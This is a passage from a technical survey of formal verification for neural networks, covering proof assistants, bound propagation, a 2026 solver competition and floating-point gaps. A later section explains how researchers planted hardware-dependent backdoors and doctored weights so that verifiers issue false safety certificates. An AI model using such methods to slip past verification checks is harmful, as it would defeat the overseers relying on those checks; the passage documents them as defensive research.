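The car is a toy example, as Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a simulated device that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Every 12 hours, a network sets the dose based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must stay below a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives.

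In their model, the concentration after a dose rises and then falls along a curve made of two exponentials, which Marabou can't handle. But the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. The network therefore needs to satisfy only a linear condition:

current concentration + K · dose ≤ limit,

where K is a constant for each patient. Suppose the limit is 40 units, the current concentration is 30, and each 100 mg adds 2 units at the peak. The network may then give at most 500 mg.

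The exponentials appear only in the Rocq proof, which assumes that each dose reaches its peak before the next one arrives. The contribution of earlier doses can therefore only fall after a new dose arrives, so the total never exceeds the concentration at that moment plus the new dose's peak. The induction over doses works like the induction over time steps for the car.

The property still had to change because the solver, Marabou, can't handle strict inequalities, and the negation of "at most the limit" is "strictly above the limit". Sirman and colleagues instead had to require a total strictly below the limit, which is impossible for a patient already at the limit. They therefore split the property in two. For patients at up to 99% of the limit, the total must stay strictly below the limit. For patients above 99%, the network must output less than a tiny amount that counts as no dose. They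 then proved in Rocq that the two parts together are sufficient.

The formal theorem also covers less than its description in words. Its formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses the controller gives. It omits the patient's starting concentration, even though that influences the first dose. The theorem therefore bounds the true concentration only for patients who start with none of the drug in their blood. This should be easy to repair, since the leftover drug only declines, but a proof assistant can't detect the omission.

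The patient model is also a weak point because it assumes that patients swallow the drug. For severe infections, hospitals give vancomycin through a vein, since the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues deliberately used simple equations, trained the network on synthetic data and did not evaluate how well it treats patients. Their work is good evidence that the method can handle continuous processes, but not that this controller would be safe in a hospital.

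### Specifications beyond control tasks

Both controllers have a few inputs with known units, and simple equations link their outputs to the harm in question. Daggitt and colleagues write that Vehicle isn't easy to apply to language or vision, where nobody has a clear criterion of correctness. The inputs are also hard to specify. A picture classifier only needs to be right on pictures it could encounter, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. Specifications therefore tend to cover small regions around the training pictures.

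In 2024, Dalrymple and co-authors proposed a far more ambitious use of specifications, called "guaranteed safe AI". An AI system would come with a world model that describes mathematically how its actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The car fits this scheme well, with its equations of motion as the world model, staying on the road as the specification, and Marabou and Agda together as the verifier. Dalrymple and co-authors want to extend the scheme to AI systems with much broader effects.

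Dickson objected later that year that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. He also argued that the most serious dangers from AI involve biology and human behaviour, which are too complex to model in the necessary detail, and that nobody could collect enough data about the starting conditions.

One reply to the first objection is that all engineering relies on models, and bridge calculations are useful even though they assume idealised steel. The proposal also does not require certainty, since a world model can include uncertainty and a guarantee can be a limit on a probability. This reply seems right to me only for systems like bridges, whose models engineers have long tested. Nobody has a comparably tested model of how people react to a persuasive message, so Dickson's second objection still applies to such effects.

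Another reply is to specify less. Daggitt and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the safety-critical properties can be formally verified and the network is free to optimise everything else. The specification for the car covers only staying on the road, not good driving in general. This approach works where harm depends on a few measurable quantities.

Even then, the same difficulty can arise in the proof's assumptions. The car's proof assumes that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. If a second network estimated the position from camera pictures, someone would have to prove that its error stays within this limit for every picture the camera could take, and nobody can define that set. Daggitt and colleagues point to research on statistical guarantees for such sensors. But if each reading independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the error limit, a journey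 of 100,000 steps would have about a 63% chance of including at least one such reading, and the theorem would not cover what the car does after that.

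## Machine learning frameworks built inside proof assistants

In the proof about the car in a crosswind, Agda never reads the network's weights. Other researchers have built machine learning frameworks inside proof assistants, so that the network, the program that trains it and the proofs about it are all in one language.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. The user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and a small component called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. In Lean, which is also a general programming language, a theorem is a type and a proof is a value of that type, so the kernel is a type checker. For example, a proof of "ReLU(x) ≥ 0 for every x" is a function that takes any number x and returns a proof that ReLU(x) ≥ 0. The type of the returned proof depends on the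 value of x, so the kernel has to check dependent types.

Few people write such values by hand. They mostly use tactics, which are programs that construct proofs. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it can't make the kernel accept a false theorem, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

The kernel can't check that the definitions match what the author intended. If someone mistakenly defines ReLU as min(z, 0), Lean will accept correct proofs about the wrong function. Anyone relying on a theorem therefore has to read its statement and the definitions, but can skip the proof.

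### Certigrad and MLCert

In 2017, Selsam, Liang and Dill presented Certigrad, a training system written in an early version of Lean. It handles models that make random choices, so it has to estimate gradients from samples. They proved that these estimates are unbiased, meaning they equal the true gradient on average. The proof treats numbers as exact, but the running program uses floating-point numbers and an outside library for tensor arithmetic.

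Bagnall and Stewart's MLCert (2019), built in Coq (now called Rocq), deals with the error of a trained model on new data. Suppose training picks one network from a finite set H, using m examples drawn independently from some source. A standard bound of this kind holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every network in H:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

H is finite if each weight has a fixed number of bits. With 100 weights of 16 bits, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.10, so a network with 3% training error has at most about 13% true error. With 10,000 weights, the term is about 0.96 and the bound is almost useless. Even a good bound limits only the average error on data from the same source, so it doesn't rule out a bad answer on a particular input.

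### One graph for running and proving

The most ambitious framework so far is TorchLean, which *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents as a version of PyTorch's programming style inside Lean. Its tensor types include the tensors' shapes, and programmers have to request broadcasting explicitly.

A TorchLean tensor is a function from positions to numbers. For example, a tensor of shape [2, 3] takes a row, 0 or 1, and returns a function that takes a column, 0, 1 or 2, and returns a number. This definition suits proofs because two tensors are equal if they agree at every position, however a computer stores them. But it is less suited to computation, since each training step wraps another function around the old weights. TorchLean therefore has an operation that rebuilds a tensor as an array with the same entries.

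TorchLean converts programs into computation graphs. A graph is a numbered list of operations, each of which can use only earlier results. For a layer, the list could be "multiply x by W", "add b" and "apply ReLU". TorchLean can evaluate the list from top to bottom using exact real numbers, a bit-level model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, or intervals.

PyTorch models are usually exported to an ONNX file before they reach a verifier, and any translation along the way can change the function. TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, compute gradients and derive bounds. George and colleagues prove that the translation from program to graph preserves the output for a simple class of programs, but not yet for every program a user can write. A graph also has a fixed length, so if the number of steps in a loop depends on the data, the programmer has to choose a length and unroll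 the loop.

### A value used twice

Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, goes through the graph in reverse and works out how much the final output would change if each intermediate value rose slightly. It's easy to get wrong when several later operations use the same value. Take the graph for y = (2x)² + 3 · (2x), which computes 2x once and uses it twice:

| Node | Value at x = 1 | Change in y per unit change |
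|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 · 7 = 14 |
| v = 2x | 2 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| p = v² | 4 | 1 |
| q = 3v | 6 | 1 |
| y = p + q | 10 | 1 |

Backpropagation fills in the last column from the bottom up. The value v affects y through p, at a rate of 2v = 4, and through q, at a rate of 3. These contributions add up to 7, and since v changes twice as fast as x, the gradient with respect to x is 14. A program that overwrote the first contribution with the second would return 6 or 8, depending on the order. It would still run, and training might make some progress. Real networks constantly reuse values, as when attention computes queries, keys and values from the same input.

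George and colleagues prove that backpropagation handles this correctly in every graph built from supported operations. Write DG(x) for the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. Given a graph G, an input x and a vector ȳ with one entry per output, the theorem is

backprop(G, x, ȳ) = DG(x)ᵀ · ȳ.

The transposed matrix DG(x)ᵀ is the adjoint of the derivative. If the graph has a single output, such as a loss, and ȳ = 1, the right-hand side is the gradient.

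The proof has two stages. The first compares backpropagation with a forward calculation that carries a small change in the input, δ, through the graph. It shows that the dot product of the resulting output change with ȳ equals the dot product of δ with the result of backpropagation. In the example, a change of 1 in x changes v by 2, p by 8 and q by 6, so both dot products are 14. This stage uses only algebra and works for any type of number with the necessary operations. The second stage uses calculus to show that, for real numbers, each operation's forward rule is its derivative. A new operation needs only its own short proof, and the theorem then covers every graph that contains it.

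ReLU has no derivative at 0, so for networks that use it, the theorem also requires that no ReLU unit receives an input of exactly 0. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its gradient is 1, but backpropagation returns 0 at x = 0 under the common convention that ReLU has slope 0 there.

The proved operations include matrix products, convolution, softmax, layer normalisation and attention without a mask. As of 2026, they don't include masked attention blocks or the complete GPT-style models that contain them. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. Within those limits, it holds for any weights, as Duet's privacy proofs do.

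### What correct gradients leave open

A correct gradient gives the direction in which to move the weights to lower the loss, but the loss itself may be wrong. For example, if the code for the loss contains a broadcasting mistake, correct backpropagation returns the exact gradient of what that code computes, not of the intended loss.

Training can also get stuck even when the gradients are correct. In the earlier network f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x) with weights (−1, 0.5), the ReLU unit receives a negative number for every positive x and returns 0, so both gradients are 0. If all the training examples have positive inputs, the weights never change and the network keeps returning 0 for all of them. Correct steps can also move the weights out of the safe region, as they did earlier with the same network. Finding out what a trained network does on a whole range of inputs requires calculating with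 its final weights.

### Interval and linear bounds

Verifiers often do this arithmetic by bound propagation. They start from a range for each input and compute a range for each node of the graph in turn. The simplest version uses intervals. If a value lies between l and u, its ReLU lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0). If a lies in [l₁, u₁] and b in [l₂, u₂], then a − b lies in [l₁ − u₂, u₁ − l₂].

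Interval bounds are always valid but can be very loose. Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), using two separate ReLU units, for x between 0 and 1. Then y is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives y the range [−1, 1] because it bounds each unit's output by [0, 1] separately and ignores that both outputs rise together with x. Something similar happens throughout an ordinary network, where all the units in a layer depend on the same inputs.

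A method called CROWN keeps that information by bounding each node with linear functions of the input. Since x is never negative here, ReLU(x) is x, so the lower and upper bounds on each unit are both the line x. The subtraction then gives x − x, which is exactly 0.

CROWN isn't always exact. If a unit's input z can be negative or positive, with l < 0 < u, CROWN encloses the bent graph of ReLU between two straight lines:

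α · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l).

The lower line is valid for any α from 0 to 1. Suppose x in the example now ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line is (x + 1)/2. With α = 0, the bounds on y are [−1, 1] again, no better than interval bounds. With α = ½, the upper bound is (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½ and the lower bound is −½. The α-CROWN version searches for good values of α by gradient ascent.

A verifier can get an even tighter bound by splitting the range at 0. Between −1 and 0 both units return 0, and between 0 and 1 both return x, so y = 0 in each half. Repeating such splits wherever the bounds are too loose is called branch and bound. It can eventually settle hard cases, but it creates many subproblems.

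### Replaying a solver's certificate

Finding a good α takes a search, but checking the resulting bound takes one pass through the graph, because every α from 0 to 1 is valid. TorchLean therefore leaves the search to an outside solver, which can run on a GPU and writes a certificate with the bounds for each node and the values of α. Lean then recomputes each node's bounds from those of the nodes before it. It rejects the certificate if the solver's numbers don't match, and otherwise checks that the final bounds imply the property.

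A certificate may also label a ReLU unit as always active (its input is never negative) or always inactive. Lean accepts the label only if it is consistent with the unit's interval. If a certificate splits the inputs into regions, Lean must also check that the regions together cover the whole input range, and the checking time grows with the number of regions.

The solver therefore doesn't need to be simple or free of bugs, since a wrong certificate should fail the check. But TorchLean doesn't yet run the full branch-and-bound search itself, and support for the certificate formats of several other families of solvers is future work.

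### How many properties TorchLean could prove

George and colleagues tried the method on 30 robustness properties of networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of pictures.

| Method | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, in Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN, in Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN in Lean, with α from an outside solver | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
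| α-CROWN, outside solver on a CPU | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN, outside solver on a GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

A method may fail to prove a true property because its bounds are too loose. Importing α made the Lean check faster but didn't let it prove any more properties. George and colleagues think further progress would need tighter bounds on the middle layers, or splitting. The outside solver's 13 results would count as Lean results only after Lean replayed their certificates.

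A second test used a linear classifier for pictures of digits measuring 8 by 8 pixels. It labelled 349 of 360 test pictures correctly. For 318 of the 360, Lean's checker confirmed that no change of up to 0.02 per pixel could alter the label, taking about 0.03 milliseconds per picture. This share is high, but the problem is very easy because the classifier has only 650 parameters and no ReLU units, so an exact answer needs no search. Class y's lead over class k can fall by at most 0.02 times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights.

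The checker uses a weaker test, which compares the lowest possible score for the chosen class with the highest possible score for each other class. Suppose a pixel has weight 3 for one class and weight 2 for another. Changing the pixel by 0.02 changes the lead by at most 0.02, but the separate bounds allow for a change of 0.1. As with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the test doesn't account for both scores depending on the same pixel, so some of the 42 uncertified pictures may still be robust.

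The third result is that training was much slower in TorchLean than in PyTorch. To show that a controller brings a system to rest, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling as the system moves. In one stage of the experiment, a program searched for states where a learned Lyapunov function violated the required conditions, then adjusted the networks to remove the violations. This took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long. TorchLean was running its bit-level model of floating-point arithmetic, which simulates every addition and multiplication in software. The slowdown affects training inside Lean but not checking a finished certificate, so at present it makes sense to train elsewhere and then import the weights into Lean.

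### What run-time floats do to the trusted base

A program written in Lean checked the six MNIST properties using Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, but Lean's kernel has not proved them. George and colleagues call a result "checked" if such a program has examined it and returned "true", and "proved" if it is a Lean theorem.

The kernel can't confirm calculations with those numbers. Compiled code runs the arithmetic on the processor, and the kernel has no definition from which to derive, for example, that 0.1 + 0.2 is less than 0.4. A user therefore has to trust Lean's compiler, the processor's arithmetic, the checking program, and the Python script that converts the ONNX network and the property into a form Lean can read.

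Rounding can make a computed bound wrong. In Lean's standard 64-bit numbers, 1 + 10⁻¹⁷ rounds to 1, so a program that computes this sum as an upper bound stores a value slightly below the true bound. An error this small matters only when a property holds by a very small margin, but an attacker can look for such cases, and researchers have used rounding errors to build real counterexamples to verified networks. Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up prevents this problem. TorchLean can do this with its bit-by-bit model, and George and colleagues prove that the resulting intervals contain the exact values. For the MNIST test, they used the faster built-in numbers instead.

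| Claim | Status in TorchLean |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation is correct for supported operations on real numbers | Proved |
| Interval bounds contain every node's value, for supported operations | Proved |
| Six MNIST properties hold | Checked by a program using run-time floats |
| Code on the GPU computes what the definitions describe | Tested or assumed |
| A processor's 32-bit arithmetic matches the bit-by-bit model | Assumed |

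The GPU row also shows why definitions matter. FlashAttention is a method for computing attention quickly on a GPU by processing the scores in blocks. In a simplified listing, George and colleagues define the fast operator as ordinary attention and then prove the two equal. Lean accepts the proof in one step because the two are the same by definition. George and colleagues state clearly that their attention theorems don't concern any actual GPU program, but someone who read only the theorem's name might think they do.

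Even with these gaps, replaying a certificate is better than trusting a solver, because the checker is much smaller and part of its reasoning has been proved correct. Readers can't tell from the phrase "verified in Lean" which kind of check a result passed.

### Outside solvers in 2026

The annual verification competition shows how much further solvers get when a proof assistant doesn't have to check their results. In the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It uses the same kind of linear bounds as TorchLean, but adds splitting and runs on a GPU.

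Splitting accounts for much of the gap. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a minimal tool that looks for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting. It proved 544 properties. It proved 54 of the 186 problems for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, while α,β-CROWN proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. The bounds that Lean computes itself are closer to SuperSimple's than to α,β-CROWN's.

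The 94% needs careful reading because many of the problems are easy. Nearly a third of the main track, 1,080 problems, comes from one benchmark in which networks of about 4,000 parameters classify sentences. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the property concerns only the small network that receives them. Larger networks are harder, but α,β-CROWN still settled 160 of 200 problems on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, 127 of them with proofs. On a new benchmark built partly from problems it had previously failed to settle, it settled 38 of 60.

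In the competition, a tool that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. A tool that reports a proof supplies no evidence, and its answer counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, samples many inputs and answers "proved" if the sampled outputs appear to rule out a violation. Its own developer describes these answers as unsound. The competition still counted 204 of them as correct, and they may well all be true, but SobolBox did not prove any of them.

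Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 problems settled and no recorded errors. Two researchers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A certificate would let people use its proofs without auditing its AI-written code. The organisers describe requiring proofs from solvers as a longer-term goal.

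### Proofs about small transformers

Robustness proofs cover a small region around one input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves how accurate a whole model is, for small transformers trained to return the largest of K numbers.

The obvious proof runs the model on every input and counts the correct answers. If the numbers range from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs for K = 4, which a computer can manage. For K = 10 there are about 10¹⁸. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the model works. If an analyst finds that the model pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to most, the proof can treat many inputs together and only has to bound how far the weights depart from this pattern.

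*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme. A program takes the model's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, but it will be weak or take a long time to compute. The explanation plays much the same role as α in a CROWN certificate.

Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and tested them on models from 151 training runs with different random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Each bound still depends on the model's weights.

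The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for the weights completely, and what remains looks like noise. If 100 leftover terms each lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their total is usually no more than about 1. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 10, and the next layer may magnify that further. This is the same problem that interval bounds have, and it suggests that the method will have trouble with deep models. *Evaluating Explanations* cites later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that uses the same approach. Finding the largest number is much simpler than what a language model with billions of weights does.

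### Theorems about networks of any size

Network size matters much less when a theorem doesn't depend on particular weights. In *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025) proved in Lean that Hopfield networks, which store patterns and recall them from partial or noisy versions, settle into a stable state. Each unit is either 1 or −1, any two units influence each other equally, and the units update one at a time according to the weighted sum of the others.

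The idea of the proof is to assign each state an energy that no update can raise. Since n units have only 2ⁿ states, the changes must eventually stop. The argument holds for any number of units and any weights that satisfy the symmetry condition. Without such conditions, it can fail. Cipollina and colleagues also checked a three-unit network with one-way connections, which stops changing under one order of updates and oscillates forever under another.

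Writing the proof in Lean revealed an assumption that textbooks leave out. The order of updates must be fair, meaning that no unit is skipped forever. Otherwise, a unit that should change may never be updated, and the network may never reach a stable state. The whole project took about 16,000 lines of Lean, including about 7,100 lines of general mathematics that other projects can reuse. The convergence theorem guarantees only that the network reaches a stable state, and whether that state is the pattern someone wanted to recall depends on the weights and the starting state.

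## The difference between the verified model and the running one

Vehicle's proof about the car and the proofs of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, treat networks as functions on real numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that also ignore rounding in their own calculations. But computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results, and several programs translate a network between training and use. A true theorem about the network in the verifier's file can therefore be false of the network that runs.

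### From PyTorch to the GPU

An image classifier trained in PyTorch might have a convolution, a normalisation step that multiplies each result by one fixed number and adds another, a ReLU, and a final layer with softmax.

The programmer first exports the network to an ONNX file, which lists its operations and weights. Some exporters run the PyTorch program on a sample input and record the operations it performs. George and colleagues point out that such a recording can miss control flow. For example, if the program brightens dark pictures but the sample picture is bright, the file contains no brightening step.

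People also edit exported files. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) worked with two networks for helicopters and always had to change the exported file before they could generate C code from it. No code generator they considered supported the main operator of one network, so they rebuilt that network by hand in another tool.

A verifier or runtime then has to interpret the file. Alberti and colleagues counted 193 ONNX operators in 2025, and the set changes between versions. ONNX publishes what it calls the normative specification of the format's semantics, but the operator descriptions leave gaps. Cordeiro and colleagues found that some refer readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details. A tensor in an ONNX file can also contain 8-bit integers, whose largest value is 127, but according to Valot and colleagues the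 format doesn't define the result of 127 + 1. Two tools can therefore read the same file and compute different functions. According to ONNX (2026), the project provides its own tool for validating files only on a best-effort basis.

Next, a compiler or runtime prepares the network for the hardware. It may fuse the convolution and the normalisation. If the two layers compute s · (w · x + b) + t, the fused layer computes (s · w) · x + (s · b + t). These expressions are equal for real numbers, but computing them involves rounding at different points. Cordeiro and colleagues list other choices at this stage. The runtime may pick one of several algorithms for the convolution, softmax code may shift all the scores by a constant to avoid overflow, and mathematical libraries round functions such as exp differently.

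Finally, the GPU divides long sums among many parallel threads, and the order in which it adds the partial results can change between runs. It may also compute x · y + z with one rounding instead of two. At any of these steps, someone may lower the precision from 32 bits to 16 or 8 to save time and memory.

### A sum with two answers

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. The format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but the next number after that is 16,777,218. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 lies exactly halfway between them, and the default rule rounds it to 2²⁴. So

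(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but
1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) = 1.

The exact answer is 1, and 64-bit arithmetic gives 1 in both orders. A unit with weights 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ computes this sum when all three inputs are 1, so its output depends on the precision and the order of addition. Neither appears in the mathematical description of the network.

Rounding can lead verifiers to wrong conclusions. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that refute a verifier's robustness claims about an already trained network. Zombori and co-authors (2021) built networks with a hidden backdoor that a verifier missed because of rounding in its own calculations. The difference between real and floating-point arithmetic can also cause false alarms, since a counterexample that a verifier finds in real arithmetic may not exist in the floating-point network.

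### Backdoors that depend on the hardware

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that more careful arithmetic inside the verifier, which would have exposed Zombori and co-authors' backdoor, isn't enough to guarantee that results hold for the deployed network. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if the bounds contain every output the network can produce where it is deployed. They claim that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, and that no verifier they know of is practically sound.

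Szász and colleagues' proof uses only sums of constants. Interval arithmetic always encloses the exact sum if it rounds its bounds outwards. But if the hardware may add the numbers in any order, an interval computed in one order can miss a result produced by another. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't prevent this. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard in general, but they haven't proved it.

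The test of real verifiers used an MNIST digit classifier with added detector units. Each detector computes a sum whose result depends on the precision or the order of addition, and one of the possible results switches on a backdoor that changes the network's answers. In the table, ω is 2²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁵³ for 64-bit numbers, so ω + 1 rounds to ω.

| Detector | Result in the written order | Other possible result | Verifiers that missed the backdoor |
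|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: ω + 1 − ω | 0 | 1, at higher precision | all eight |
| Order 1: four copies of ω/4, then 1, then four copies of −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | 0 | 1 to 15 | none |
| Order 2: 512 copies of 2/512, then ω − ω | 2 | 0 | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order 3: 512 ones, then ω − ω | 512 | 0 | all eight |

The other four verifiers were DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono. β-CROWN is one of the methods behind the competition's winner.

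Order 3 shows why interval arithmetic fails. In the written order, every partial sum is a whole number that the format can represent, so nothing is rounded and the interval contains only 512. If the hardware starts with ω instead, each 1 is lost when it is added, and the result is 0. Order 1 is easier for verifiers because the written order involves rounding, which widens the interval enough to include the other results. Szász and colleagues regard the four successes on Order 2 as luck, since none of these methods guarantees them.

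Some of the backdoors worked on real systems. The altered networks classified 98.11% of test pictures correctly when the backdoor was off and 0.11% when it was on. In PyTorch on a GPU, the Order 1 backdoor was on when the network processed one picture at a time and off when it processed ten at a time. The Order 3 backdoor did not turn on in any of the eight environments tested, so in that case the verifiers missed a behaviour that is possible but was not observed.

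### Ordinary networks and doctored ones

Szász and colleagues' attack requires an attacker who chooses the weights and knows roughly where the network will run. Murray's experiments give a better idea of the risk for ordinary networks. He tested an existing certifier that computes Lipschitz bounds in exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness. It accepts a picture if the winning class's lead, called the margin, is too large for any change within the radius to remove.

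For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found pairs of inputs that the certifier wrongly declared safe, but only at radii between about 4 · 10⁻⁸ and 2 · 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii for these networks, between 0.14 and 0.3, his search found no certified test image with a nearby image that the running network labelled differently. The search could have missed some, but this suggests that rounding rarely matters when nobody has tampered with the weights.

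He then added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and changed the next layer's constants to cancel it. In real arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding errors become large enough to change some of the network's labels. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures at the usual radius. For 24 of those, Murray found a picture within that radius that the running network labelled differently, so those 24 certificates were false. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates. A company that verifies a network it downloaded therefore has more reason to worry about rounding than one that trained its own.

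### Giving ONNX files a precise meaning

Even if a verifier handles rounding perfectly, verifying a model requires knowing which function its ONNX file describes. In 2024, members of the ONNX community formed a working group, now called SONNX, to define a subset of the format for safety-critical systems. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales and the research institutes ONERA and CEA among the group's participants. According to Roy and colleagues, the group had not announced a release date as of May 2026.

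SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* formally defines some operators, such as addition and sigmoid, in Why3, a tool for proving programs correct. Each operator has a mathematical definition and a program that works on arrays as C stores them. The researchers prove that the program meets the definition, then generate C code from the program. Critical Software describes a second paper that does something similar for whole graphs of operators. Engineers can use the verified code as a reference for testing faster implementations. Such tests can catch a GPU program that interprets an operator wrongly, but they don't prove that the program is right on every input.

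Roy and colleagues designed VNN-LIB 2.0 so that they wouldn't have to wait for ONNX. Their definition of a query leaves some parts for the model format to supply, including its number types and the function that each file computes. They call a complete set of these parts a network theory, and each version of ONNX would have its own.

VNN-LIB's types also record which network a result applies to. A query that declares its tensors as `float32` is about the floating-point network. A user who declares them as `real` explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as a function on real numbers, and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the running network. The types put a previously implicit assumption into the query, but they don't make the proof any stronger.

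### What each remedy costs

One remedy is to convert the network to integers and verify the converted version. Integer addition gives the same total in any order as long as every partial sum stays within the format's range. If one falls outside it, the order can matter. For example, if the hardware replaces every result above 127 with 127, then (127 + 1) − 1 is 126, but 127 + (1 − 1) is 127.

Integer networks need different verifiers. Cordeiro and colleagues describe tools that use SMT solvers on the individual bits, or integer linear programming. Converting a network to integers can also make it less accurate. Valot and colleagues calculated that their aircraft weight estimator could tolerate output changes of up to 0.008. Across 4,288 samples, the largest change they measured was 0.0004 with 16-bit integers, 0.002 with 14-bit integers and 0.02 with 12-bit integers, so only the 12-bit version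 exceeded the limit. Other inputs could cause larger changes. A proof about the integer network would not depend on these measurements, though it would still rely on the compiler and processor being correct.

Another remedy is to keep floating-point numbers and model every bit of the arithmetic, as TorchLean can. General-purpose software verifiers already do this for C programs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error that a verifier using real numbers would miss. The activation function x / (|x| + 1) should never decrease as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for a number slightly above 15.

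"Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level" tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. Even a correct answer covers only the C program, so users must still trust the mathematical library and the compiler. The answer also does not apply to a GPU that runs different code.

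Murray's remedy is to add an error margin to a proof in real arithmetic. His certifier accepts a picture only if

margin − L · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where ε is the radius and L limits how fast the margin can change. E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the original picture, and E₂ bounds it at every picture within the radius. For example, a margin of 0.5 with L · ε = 0.4 passes the test in real arithmetic, but if E₁ and E₂ are both 0.06, it fails.

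Such bounds assume the worst case in every layer. Murray can tighten them before deployment by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how much the results differ. The table gives the share of test images that each version both certified and classified correctly.

| Pictures | Real arithmetic | 32-bit, worst-case bounds | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
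| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The penalty is small except on CIFAR-10, and the certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments. But with 16-bit arithmetic, the bounds are so large that it certifies nothing, and specialised AI chips often use 16 bits or fewer.

Murray's bound holds on paper for any order of summation, which would cover reorderings like those in Szász and colleagues' tests, but his machine-checked Rocq proof covers only left-to-right addition. The Python program that produced these figures is separate from the proof and unverified, and the theory doesn't yet cover fused operations or specialised GPU code.

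The last remedy is to fix the order of execution. Szász and colleagues note that interval bounds become practically sound if the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network. But *Nondeterminism-Aware Optimistic Verification for Floating-Point Neural Networks* (2025) warns that fixing the order on a GPU slows the network down and limits the choice of hardware. PyTorch has settings that fix the choice of algorithms, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that ONNX's own runtime has no such settings. Valot and colleagues considered reproducing the training framework's arithmetic bit for bit and judged that it would take a great deal of work, partly because the result would apply to only one version of the framework. The proof would also depend on the deployed system following the fixed order.

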